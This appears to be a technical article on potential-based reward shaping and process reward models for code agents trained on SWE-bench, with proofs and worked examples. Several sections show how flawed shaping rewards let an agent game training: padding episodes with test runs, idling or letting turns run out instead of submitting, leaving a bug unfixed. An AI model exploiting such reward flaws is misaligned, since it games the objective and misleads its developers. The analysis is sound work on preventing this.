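# Potential-based reward shaping and step-level reward models for code agents

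## Code agents, step scores and what an unchanged optimal policy means

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and reward. The designer adds extra rewards to the task's own reward so that the learner gets feedback sooner. Potential-based reward shaping restricts the form of these extra rewards. It assigns a number, the potential, to every situation the learner can be in, and the extra reward at each step is the change in potential, adjusted for any discounting of later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that extra rewards of this form do not change the best way of behaving.

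Code agents are language models that repair or extend software by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the output. Developers usually train them with a single reward at the end of each attempt, based on whether a set of tests passes. Researchers have begun to add scores for individual actions, often produced by a second trained model. These scores may help the agent learn faster, but they may also teach it something other than passing the tests, such as opening files that look relevant because doing so raises its score. The question is whether we can use the 1999 theorem to tell these two cases apart, and which of its assumptions fail when a neural network produces the scores.

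### One attempt at one issue

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard task in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and included suitable tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, and the developers' own fix is about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

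One of these issues concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function kernS, which turns a string into an expression, crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code reads a variable before assigning it a value. In an attempt at this issue, called an episode, the agent might read the report, search the repository for kernS and open the file that defines it. It might then run the example to reproduce the crash, edit the function, and run the example again, followed by some of the existing tests. The episode ends when the agent issues a submit command. The agent in *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has five tools: search, read a file, edit a file, run a shell command, and submit.

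A grader then runs two sets of tests on the edited code. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. For kernS, one of them checks that the crashing input now gives the right expression. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch edits that break something else. The agent's edit has to pass both sets, and the agent sees neither (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). SWE-bench tasks have an average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests and 120.8 tests in total. The outcome reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

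Passing the required tests is not quite the same as fixing the issue correctly. In one scikit-learn issue, a user reports that a function ignores one of its parameters. The hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with exact wording, which the developers settled in a discussion the agent cannot read, so a sensible fix scores 0. After 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for faults like this one, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Below, an "optimal" agent means one that is best at making the required tests pass.

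Most training results for code agents use SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores on it increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. It recommends SWE-bench Pro, which the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) counts among the harder, longer-horizon successors. A comparison of two training methods that start from the same model is less affected than a leaderboard, because both methods start with the same exposure to the benchmark.

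### State, action, return and advantage

The *state* at a given step is the repository together with the interaction history, meaning every command so far and its output. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the files, source code and running processes form a true state that the agent never fully sees, and the agent acts on the history alone. *TRCA* (2026) instead combines the current observation, the history and the environment's feedback into one state. Here the state includes both the repository and the history because the test results depend on the repository and the agent's next command depends on the history.

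An *action* is one command, along with any reasoning the model writes before it. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state; here it is the language model itself. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), says that γ is commonly 1 for language models because episodes have a finite length. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the return is 1 or 0, so the expected return is the agent's success rate. A smaller γ changes the objective by also rewarding the agent for succeeding in fewer actions. At γ = 0.99, a success on the 64th action counts for only about 0.53.

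The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose an agent that has just opened the right SymPy file solves the issue 60% of the time. If an edit raises its chances to 90%, that edit has an advantage of 0.3. If another edit lowers them to 40%, its advantage is −0.2. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

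### One reward for a hundred actions

The training algorithm has to estimate these advantages from finished episodes, and the episodes are long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a SWE-bench setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Agents in Cui and colleagues' experiments averaged roughly 80 to 120 turns.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes no attempt to tell the turns apart. It came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples G attempts at the same task, computes for attempt i

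Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

and uses that one number as the advantage of every token in the attempt. Golubev and colleagues sample ten attempts per task. If three of the ten pass, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each passing attempt gets about +1.53 and each failing one about −0.65. The +1.53 goes to the decisive edit and equally to twenty turns of aimless searching before it. An attempt that found the right function and then botched the last line gets −0.65 throughout, for the finding as much as for the botching. If all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches nothing.

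This is the credit-assignment problem. Zhang estimates from a scaling argument that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse in a 100-turn episode than in a single answer. Training can succeed despite this problem. Golubev and colleagues raised a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter open model from about 20% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, using only the final test result and a penalty for overlong attempts as rewards. They still describe the updates as noisy and inefficient, and they list intermediate rewards, such as credit for passing some of the tests, among the possible remedies.

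### Step scores and their three uses

A *step score* is any number that a person or program assigns to a single action or to the state it leads to. A fixed rule can produce one, for example by counting how many hidden tests pass after each edit. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a learned model that produces step scores. Zhang regards PRMs as credit assignment under another name, since scoring each step in effect divides up the final reward. He adds that the scores remain predictions, or proxies, until someone checks them against what happens when the agent actually continues from that point.

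Whether a scorer is learned is separate from whether it scores individual steps. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a learned scorer that takes a whole finished attempt as input and outputs the probability it assigns to "yes, resolved" rather than "no". This score substitutes for the outcome reward, so it gives no more information about any individual turn than the tests do.

What a step score does to an agent depends heavily on where it enters.

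When a step score is used **as a reward**, the designer adds it to the reward for that step, and the algorithm maximizes the new total. In software engineering, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) supplements the pass-or-fail result of the tests during training with scores from a PRM that grades intermediate steps against a rubric. *DeepSeekMath* had already described a version of GRPO that uses step scores this way, setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores of all the steps from that token on.

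The designer can use the score as a **training weight**, leaving the reward unchanged and adding the score to the action's estimated advantage. Cui and colleagues do this by adding an outcome part, which is the same for every step of an attempt, to a process part, which varies from step to step.

At run time, a PRM can score several candidate actions that the agent proposes, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) does this without any reinforcement learning. Dihan and Khan scored the steps of recorded attempts with hand-written rules that checked whether the command ran, whether it touched a relevant file and whether it repeated an earlier one. They then trained a model to predict those scores and used its predictions to choose the agent's actions.

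A step score has a different effect when it is used as a reward than when it is used as a training weight on a single action. Suppose an agent breaks a working test at step 20 and repairs it at step 21, and the two steps score −0.2 and +0.2. As rewards with γ = 1, the scores cancel in the return from step 20 and from every earlier step. As training weights they do not cancel, because the −0.2 applies only to the break and the +0.2 only to the repair. The 1999 theorem is about rewards, so a method that puts a potential difference into the advantage needs a further argument to show that the optimal policy is unchanged. Using the scores to choose among candidates at run time is even further from the theorem's setting. The language model's weights stay the same, but the agent behaves differently because its policy now includes the rule that picks the top-scoring candidate.

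### Three things that "unchanged" can mean

Papers on shaping often write that the policy, or the optimal policy, stays the same. The phrase covers three claims of very different strength.

In the weakest sense, an unchanged optimal policy means that the *set of optimal policies* is the same with and without the extra reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) attributes this property to potential-based shaping and characterizes all the reward changes that share it. Many plausible additions to the reward lack it. Golubev and colleagues, for example, use a length penalty that grows linearly past a threshold and reaches −1 at the maximum number of turns. A patch that passes on the last permitted turn earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a quick failure. On an issue that takes every available turn to solve, giving up at once is therefore also optimal. The penalty may well be worth having, but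 it changes the set of optimal policies.

In practice, however, no network in training comes close to an optimal policy, which would solve every issue that can be solved. Suppose three policies have success rates of 100%, 60% and 40%, and an altered reward gives them expected returns of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. The first policy is still optimal, but if the network can represent only the other two, training on the altered reward favours the one with the 40% success rate.

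A stronger claim is that shaping preserves the *ranking of all policies*, including those that a given network can represent. If this holds, a reachable policy that solves more issues than another also has the higher return after shaping. Potential-based shaping also preserves this ranking when its conditions hold, because it shifts every policy's expected return from a given starting state by the same amount.

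The strongest claim is that *training ends at the same policy* with or without shaping, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem compares returns, but the end point of a training run also depends on where the run starts, which actions it tries, how it estimates advantages and when it stops. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* makes this precise for several classical algorithms that learn a table of action values. A learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts from different initial values, set by the potential. Good initial values can save a great deal of training time and bad ones can waste it, so two runs stopped after the same number of steps, one with shaping and one without, may produce quite different agents.

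With language models, the end point of training can shift even when the reward stays the same. Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generates the attempts, and the new version silently turned on filters that cut off unlikely tokens. Results improved at first, then deteriorated within 5 to 10 iterations, and recovered once the team restored unfiltered sampling. They also warn against the common practice of discarding attempts that overrun the context limit, because many of those attempts are loops, and an agent that is never penalized for looping may loop more. When Cui and colleagues replaced their outcome advantage with GRPO's and kept the step credit, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 63.8% to 62.7%, a difference that could be chance. The sampling result is less likely to be chance, because performance recovered when the filters were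 removed.

The theorem covers only the set of optimal policies and the ranking of policies. If an agent solves fewer issues after its developers add step scores, the scores may have changed which policies are optimal, or they may have left the optimal policies unchanged but made them take longer to learn. The success rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so one has to check the formula for the step scores.

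## The shaping theorem and its proof

The formula to look for is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before an action a, s′ is the state after it, and Φ is the potential. The agent trains on R + F, the task's own reward plus the shaping reward. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that R + F and R have the same optimal policies for any function Φ.

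The theorem requires the γ in F to be the discount factor used in the agent's return, and the original version also requires Φ to depend only on the state. When γ = 1, every policy must also eventually reach a terminal state, Φ must be zero there, and the agent can receive no reward afterward. A turn limit ensures that every code-agent episode ends, but the designer has to set Φ to zero in terminal states, since a nonzero value there can change which policies are optimal.

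### Subtracting the potential from the Bellman equation

Write Q*(s, a) for the highest expected return an agent can get after taking action a in state s. The Bellman equation splits this return into the next reward and the best that can follow it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

E averages over the states s′ that the action might lead to, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. The part taken away can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′:

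Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The two potentials after R are exactly F. If we write Q̂ for Q* − Φ, the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the task with reward R + F. Under the conditions above it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values of the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action before shaping is still the best afterwards.

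The same subtraction works for any policy π, with an average over the policy's actions in place of the maximum. The policy's action values and state values both fall by Φ(s), so its advantages do not change. If the state in the SymPy example has a potential of 0.5, its value falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the values of the two edits fall from 0.9 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to −0.1. The advantages are still 0.3 and −0.2.

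### Adding up an episode

We can also prove the theorem without the Bellman equation, by adding up the shaping rewards of a single episode. If the episode visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends are left. For an episode of T actions with return G, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the shaped return as

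G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the starting and ending heights, not on the path.

The potential at the end of an episode is zero by assumption. In a task that never ends, the factor γᵀ drives the final potential term to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way, the shaped return is G − Φ(s₀), and the agent cannot influence its starting state.

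Since this holds for every episode, it holds on average for every policy, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. Take the three policies from earlier, with success rates of 100%, 60% and 40%. If Φ(s₀) is 0.2, their expected returns become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If a network can represent only the last two, the policy that solves 60% of issues is still the better one. When training covers many issues, Φ(s₀) may differ between them, but the agent doesn't choose its issues, so every policy's average return falls by the same amount, the average starting potential.

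Potential-based rewards have no effect on GRPO if a developer adds them to the outcome reward and gives GRPO only the total for each attempt. All attempts at the same issue start in the same state, so shaping shifts every total by −Φ(s₀). The group's mean shifts by the same amount and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are the same as without shaping. Potential-based rewards can make a difference only to an algorithm that uses the rewards of individual steps.

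### Three attempts at a fix, and a bonus for running tests

Suppose an issue has four fail-to-pass tests, which the training software can run after each edit. Let γ = 1, and let Φ be the share of the four tests that currently pass, except that Φ = 0 once the agent submits. All four tests fail at the start, so Φ(s₀) = 0. The table shows three episodes.

| Episode | Φ after each action | F for each action | Sum of F | Outcome reward | Return |
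|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fix: edit, edit, submit | 0.5, 1, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial fix: edit, edit, submit | 0.5, 0.75, 0 | +0.5, +0.25, −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour: edit, break a test, repair it, edit, submit | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 0 | +0.5, −0.25, +0.25, +0.5, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the agent submits, Φ drops to zero, which cancels the shaping reward from its edits. The partial fix therefore gains nothing overall from the three tests it repaired, and the detour loses nothing. The agent cannot keep the shaping reward by refusing to submit, provided that Φ also drops to zero when the turn limit ends the episode. A patch that fixes all four target tests but breaks a pass-to-pass test reaches a potential of 1, loses it at the end of the episode, and finishes with a return of 0.

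Shaping changes when the agent gets feedback on its progress. The first edit earns +0.5 immediately, even if the episode later fails. An algorithm that updates its value estimates after every step can learn from that reward before any attempt has passed all the tests.

A designer might instead set F to a flat bonus of 0.05 for every test run, to encourage the agent to check its work. Suppose the agent has 100 actions, the last of which is to submit. If it fixes the issue in eight actions, runs the tests once and submits, it earns 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. If it uses the 90 remaining actions for more test runs before submitting, it earns 1 + 91 × 0.05 = 5.55. An agent that never touches the code and runs the tests 99 times earns 4.95, more than four times the return of the quick fix.

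On this easy issue, the best policy still fixes the code and then pads the episode with test runs. But each action other than running the tests forgoes a reward of 0.05, so a fix that takes more than 20 such actions loses more reward than the 1 it earns. If the fix takes 30, fixing the code and padding the episode earns 1 + 69 × 0.05 = 4.45. Running the tests 99 times and leaving the bug in place earns 4.95, so that becomes the optimal policy.

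The flat bonus is also a change in a potential, because the state includes the interaction history and Φ can be 0.05 times the number of test runs so far. But that potential isn't zero at the end of the episode. If it were, submitting would take away all the reward from test runs, and the agent would gain nothing by padding. So a difference-form reward, which equals the change in some score between steps, can still alter the optimum.

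In the historical example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Its first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

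Suppose an agent moves along a row of squares. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it could by going to the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each square towards the goal, each step back also subtracts 3. The round trip then gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

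### What the converse does and does not rule out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. The course notes *Inverse RL* state that if F is not potential-based, there are transitions and a reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. This does not mean that F does harm in the environment where the designer wants to use it.

A short argument in *Calculus on MDPs* shows that requiring F to preserve the optimal policies for every R is as demanding as requiring it to preserve the ranking of all policies. Suppose R is zero everywhere. All policies earn nothing, so all of them are optimal, and F keeps them all optimal only if they have the same expected return under F alone. The flat bonus fails this condition because, with nothing else to earn, the agent does best by running tests. If F meets the condition, adding it to any other R shifts the expected return of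 every policy by the same constant, which preserves their ranking.

For one particular R, F can leave the optimal policies unchanged without being potential-based. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.5 for a submission that passes all the required tests. Passing and failing episodes now receive different totals of F, so F is not potential-based. But the agent's reward is 1.5 times what it was, so the same policies are optimal. The converse still holds because the same bonus would change the optimum in some other task, such as one that gives a reward of 0.3 for leaving the repository untouched.

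The original proof of the converse allows any action to lead from any state to any other. In a real repository, the designer can rule out some transitions. For example, reading a file does not make four failing tests pass. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse usually holds even with this knowledge. It still holds if, whenever two different next states are possible, separate actions could lead to them. A flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, violates this condition because both results follow from the same command.

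Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are safe when the environment is fixed and known. Call the original reward R₁ and the new one R₂. The two have the same optimal policies if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

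for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ plays the part of a new optimal value function. The designer may choose it freely and then set the rewards so that the optimal actions just reach it and all the others fall short, by any amount. Potential-based shaping is the special case in which Ψ = V* − Φ, where V* is the original optimal value, and every action falls short by as much as it did before.

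This allows much that potential-based shaping doesn't. For example, a designer could deduct 0.1, or 10, for every action that lowers the best achievable chance of success, and nothing for the others, without changing the optimal policies. But the designer would need to know which actions lower that chance, and for an unsolved issue this nearly amounts to knowing the fix. Potential-based shaping requires no such knowledge, which is a large part of its appeal.

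Rewards that many developers would find reasonable can produce the reversed ranking in the earlier example. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 1/6 for submitting a partial fix and a penalty of 0.75 for submitting a patch that breaks a working test. The reward for a full fix is still 1, so the optimal policies are unchanged on issues that a perfect agent can always solve. But a policy that solves 60% of issues and breaks a working test on the other 40% averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, while a policy that solves only 40% and submits a partial fix for the rest averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5.

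Fewer changes to the reward preserve the ranking of all policies. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of three operations: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action without changing that action's average reward. As an example of the third, if a flaky test passes half the time, the designer could add 0.1 to the reward when it passes and subtract 0.1 when it fails.

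### Inaccurate potentials, good potentials and initial values

Both proofs work for any Φ, so even a potential that is wildly inaccurate or unrelated to progress leaves the optimum unchanged. For instance, if Φ in the test example is minus the share of target tests that pass, the full fix receives shaping rewards of −0.5, −0.5 and then +1 on submission. The agent is penalized for each repair, but the last shaping reward cancels the penalties, so its return is still 1.

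A bad potential can slow learning considerably. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each square received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In the other, the random potential ranged from 0 to the agent's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents in both versions learned more slowly than an agent without shaping, but they still arrived at the 41-step route. A maze is small enough for an agent to explore thoroughly, but a code agent with a bad potential may run out of training budget long before it recovers.

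A good potential speeds learning up. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which every step costs 1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This is an estimate of the (negative) return still to come. They also tried half that potential. In a harder version, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential is

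Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals achieved and t is an estimate of the steps to the goal. With two flags collected, it equals −t/2. Counting the tests that a code agent has fixed follows the same idea. They found that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can shorten learning substantially.

All these potentials are attempts to approximate V*, the optimal value function. If Φ equals V* exactly, the expected reward for an action becomes

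E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is the advantage of the action under optimal play, which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. The agent no longer has to work out the distant consequences of an action, because its next reward already reflects them on average. The optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero, which the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call remarkable. The notes also credit Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the 1999 theorem.

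For a code agent with γ = 1, however, V* is of limited use as a potential. It equals 1 in every state from which a perfect agent still has time to fix the issue, so it gives no credit for finding the right function. At γ = 0.99, V* rises with progress, because a state k actions away from a successful submission has value 0.99^(k − 1). Another possible potential is a fixed, imperfect agent's success rate from each state. This rate distinguishes many more states and also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

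In Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values, the unshaped learner starts with Φ(s) added to each of its action values for state s. Suppose γ = 1, the shaped learner's action values start at zero, and an action with no reward of its own leads from a state with potential 0.5 to one with potential 0.75. The shaped learner receives F = 0.25 and raises its estimate by 0.25 times the learning rate. The unshaped learner starts with values of 0.5 for the first state and 0.75 for the second. The difference is also 0.25, so it raises its estimate by the same amount.

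Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections stay equal as long as both learners have the same experiences. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the learners choose actions based on the differences between values, as most methods do, they also behave identically.

In goal-reaching tasks, initial values below the true ones can make the time to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values keep that growth polynomial. A potential that is too low therefore risks the same delay. For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora suggested using Φ to initialize the table of action values instead of adding shaping rewards. Developers of code agents can't easily do this, because a language model trained with GRPO has no such table.

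## Episode endings, discounting and changing potentials

Potential-based shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return of an episode of T actions. The agent cannot affect the starting potential, so the guarantee depends on the final potential being zero and the intermediate potentials canceling. Several ordinary choices in an agent's training code can violate these conditions.

### Submitting a patch

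Grześ (2017) gave an example of a nonzero final potential in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can end the episode at a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or at a dead end with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the step into the goal is worth 100 + 10γ and the step into the dead end is worth 1,000γ. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent does best by going to the dead end.

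A code agent can face the same choice. In the earlier issue with four failing tests, Φ is the share that pass and γ = 1. The agent can write a cautious patch that always fixes exactly three of the tests, or attempt a rewrite that solves the issue 30% of the time and otherwise fixes nothing. If Φ keeps its value when the agent submits, the cautious patch earns 0.75 from shaping, while the rewrite averages 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.6 from shaping and the success reward combined. The optimal policy then never solves the issue. Some published rewards for code agents keep the terminal potential in this way.

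Setting the final state's potential to zero makes the last shaping reward −0.75, which cancels the 0.75 the agent collected earlier. Giving no shaping reward for the final action, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, fails because the agent keeps the 0.75 it collected before submitting. A state needs zero potential only in episodes that end there. It can have its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

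Grześ also showed that with γ = 1, the potential at the end of an episode can be any constant, not just zero, as long as it is the same at every ending. With γ below 1, a final potential of C contributes γᵀC, which depends on the episode's length, T. The common step penalty has this effect because, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per action corresponds to a potential of 1 everywhere, including at the end. The shaping total is then 0.99ᵀ − 1, or about −0.10 for 10 actions and −0.63 for 100. Every policy would lose the same amount in a task that never ended, but if the task ends, the penalty favours short episodes. This may be what the designer wants, but it is a different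 objective.

A zero terminal potential can also make an algorithm that learns from single steps undervalue the last step. A full fix brings Φ, the share of passing tests, to 1, so submitting it earns 1 − 1 = 0. Müller and Kudenko derive a range for useful potentials. When action values start at zero, this range lies strictly between the reward for an ordinary step and the reward for the goal. Multiplying the share of passing tests by 0.9 would keep the potential below the upper limit and leave a reward of 0.1 for submitting a correct fix.

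Negative potentials have the opposite problem. If Φ is minus the share of target tests that fail, an agent that immediately submits an untouched repository receives +1, because the potential rises from −1 to 0. Shaping adds the same total to every other episode, so giving up is no better than before, but the agent gets that reward sooner. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) predicts that, in a navigation task with lava, shaping will increase deaths early in training, while the policy is still close to random, even though walking into lava is never optimal.

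### Running out of turns or context

Training software often handles submissions and cut-offs separately, so a designer may remember to set Φ to zero when the agent submits but forget to do so when it runs out of turns. The table gives the returns on the four-test issue with γ = 1, assuming the grader scores only submitted patches.

| Ending | Φ never set to zero | Φ zero on submission only | Φ zero at every ending |
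|---|---|---|---|
| Full fix, submitted | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fix, turns run out | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial fix (3 of 4), submitted | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial fix (3 of 4), turns run out | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

If Φ is set to zero only when the agent submits, an agent with a partial fix gains 0.75 by letting its turns run out. Even with a full fix, it has no reason to submit. If it is 80% sure that its patch breaks none of the other tests, it averages 0.8 by submitting and gets 1 by letting its turns run out.

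Even uninformative changes to the potential matter here. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* examines what happens when a constant c is added to the potential of every nonterminal state. The shaping total falls by c if the episode reaches a terminal state, but only by c(1 − γᵀ) if it stops at the time limit and the last state keeps its potential. With γ = 1 and c = 1, the total falls by 1 when the agent submits, which cancels the whole reward for a correct fix, and doesn't change when the agent runs out of turns.

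Grześ treats any state in which an episode stops as terminal, whatever the reason, so its potential has to be zero. Setting the potential to zero there is simpler than the off-policy scheme in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), which avoids the bias from finite episodes but doubles the computation.

There is one exception. Some algorithms treat a cut-off as an interruption and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. In the shaped task that estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), so the final state should keep its potential, which then cancels:

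γᵀΦ(s_T) + γᵀ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γᵀV(s_T)

This suits a time limit that exists only for convenience in training. A code agent usually has a turn limit in deployment too, and GRPO has no value estimate to add, so zero is the right choice.

Some systems end the episode when the context fills up, and the same rule applies. Others shorten the history, for example by replacing old output with a summary, and let the agent continue. The episode has not ended, so Φ should not be zero, but the scorer may rate the shortened history differently. Suppose γ = 1 and the score drops from 0.7 to 0.4. The agent received 0.7 for reaching the state and loses only 0.4 on leaving it, so it keeps 0.3. It could learn to fill its context when shortening lowers its score. The designer can restore the cancellation by treating the shortening as a separate step with a shaping reward of −0.3.

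### A missing discount factor

Designers often reward the plain change in a score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the factor γ. This is correct when γ = 1. When the return is discounted, the total is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ now appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, which leaves (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). For s₂ the remainder is γ(1 − γ)Φ(s₂), and so on. With a terminal potential of zero, the whole episode adds up to

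−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t)

where the sum runs over the states between the first and the last. The agent therefore earns a small reward for every step it spends in a state with a high potential.

For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent has 100 actions. Its first two edits fix three of the four tests, taking Φ to 0.5 and then to 0.75. If it submits at once, its return is 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.99² × 0.75 ≈ 0.01. If it does nothing useful until its hundredth action and then submits, the final deduction shrinks to 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.75 ≈ 0.28 and the return is 0.47. The agent could instead use its third action for a rewrite that either solves the issue or fixes nothing, and then submit. This has a higher expected return than idling only if the rewrite's chance of success is above about 47%. With the correct factor γ, idling would earn nothing, so the rewrite would be better at any chance of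 success.

A developer can also make the reverse mistake by copying F = 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) from a library into an undiscounted setup, which is common for language models. The remainder is then −0.01 times the sum of the intermediate potentials. Each extra step in a state with a potential of 1 lowers the shaped return by 0.01, while extra steps in a state with a negative potential raise it.

A related claim is that loops earn nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that any path that returns to its starting state has a net change in potential of exactly zero. That is true of the potential, but with discounting it isn't true of the shaping reward. A step away from s and a step back give

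γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[γΦ(s) − Φ(s′)] = −(1 − γ²)Φ(s)

which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. The agent still can't profit, because the loop also delays all later shaping rewards by two steps, and the delay costs exactly what the loop earned. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the result more carefully: individual steps around a loop may earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

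Rewards without the guarantee can help or harm. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for small grid-world tasks. The theorem did not cover these functions because they left out the discount correction and sometimes included other bonuses. On a task with a lava hazard, agents trained with the model's first attempt succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% without shaping, though results varied widely between runs. On a task that involves finding a key and opening a door, functions the model revised after short test runs raised the success rate from 2.3% to 97.6%.

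### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential changes whenever developers retrain the scorer. Some researchers had thought that the potential must settle down before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it need not, provided that the shaping reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

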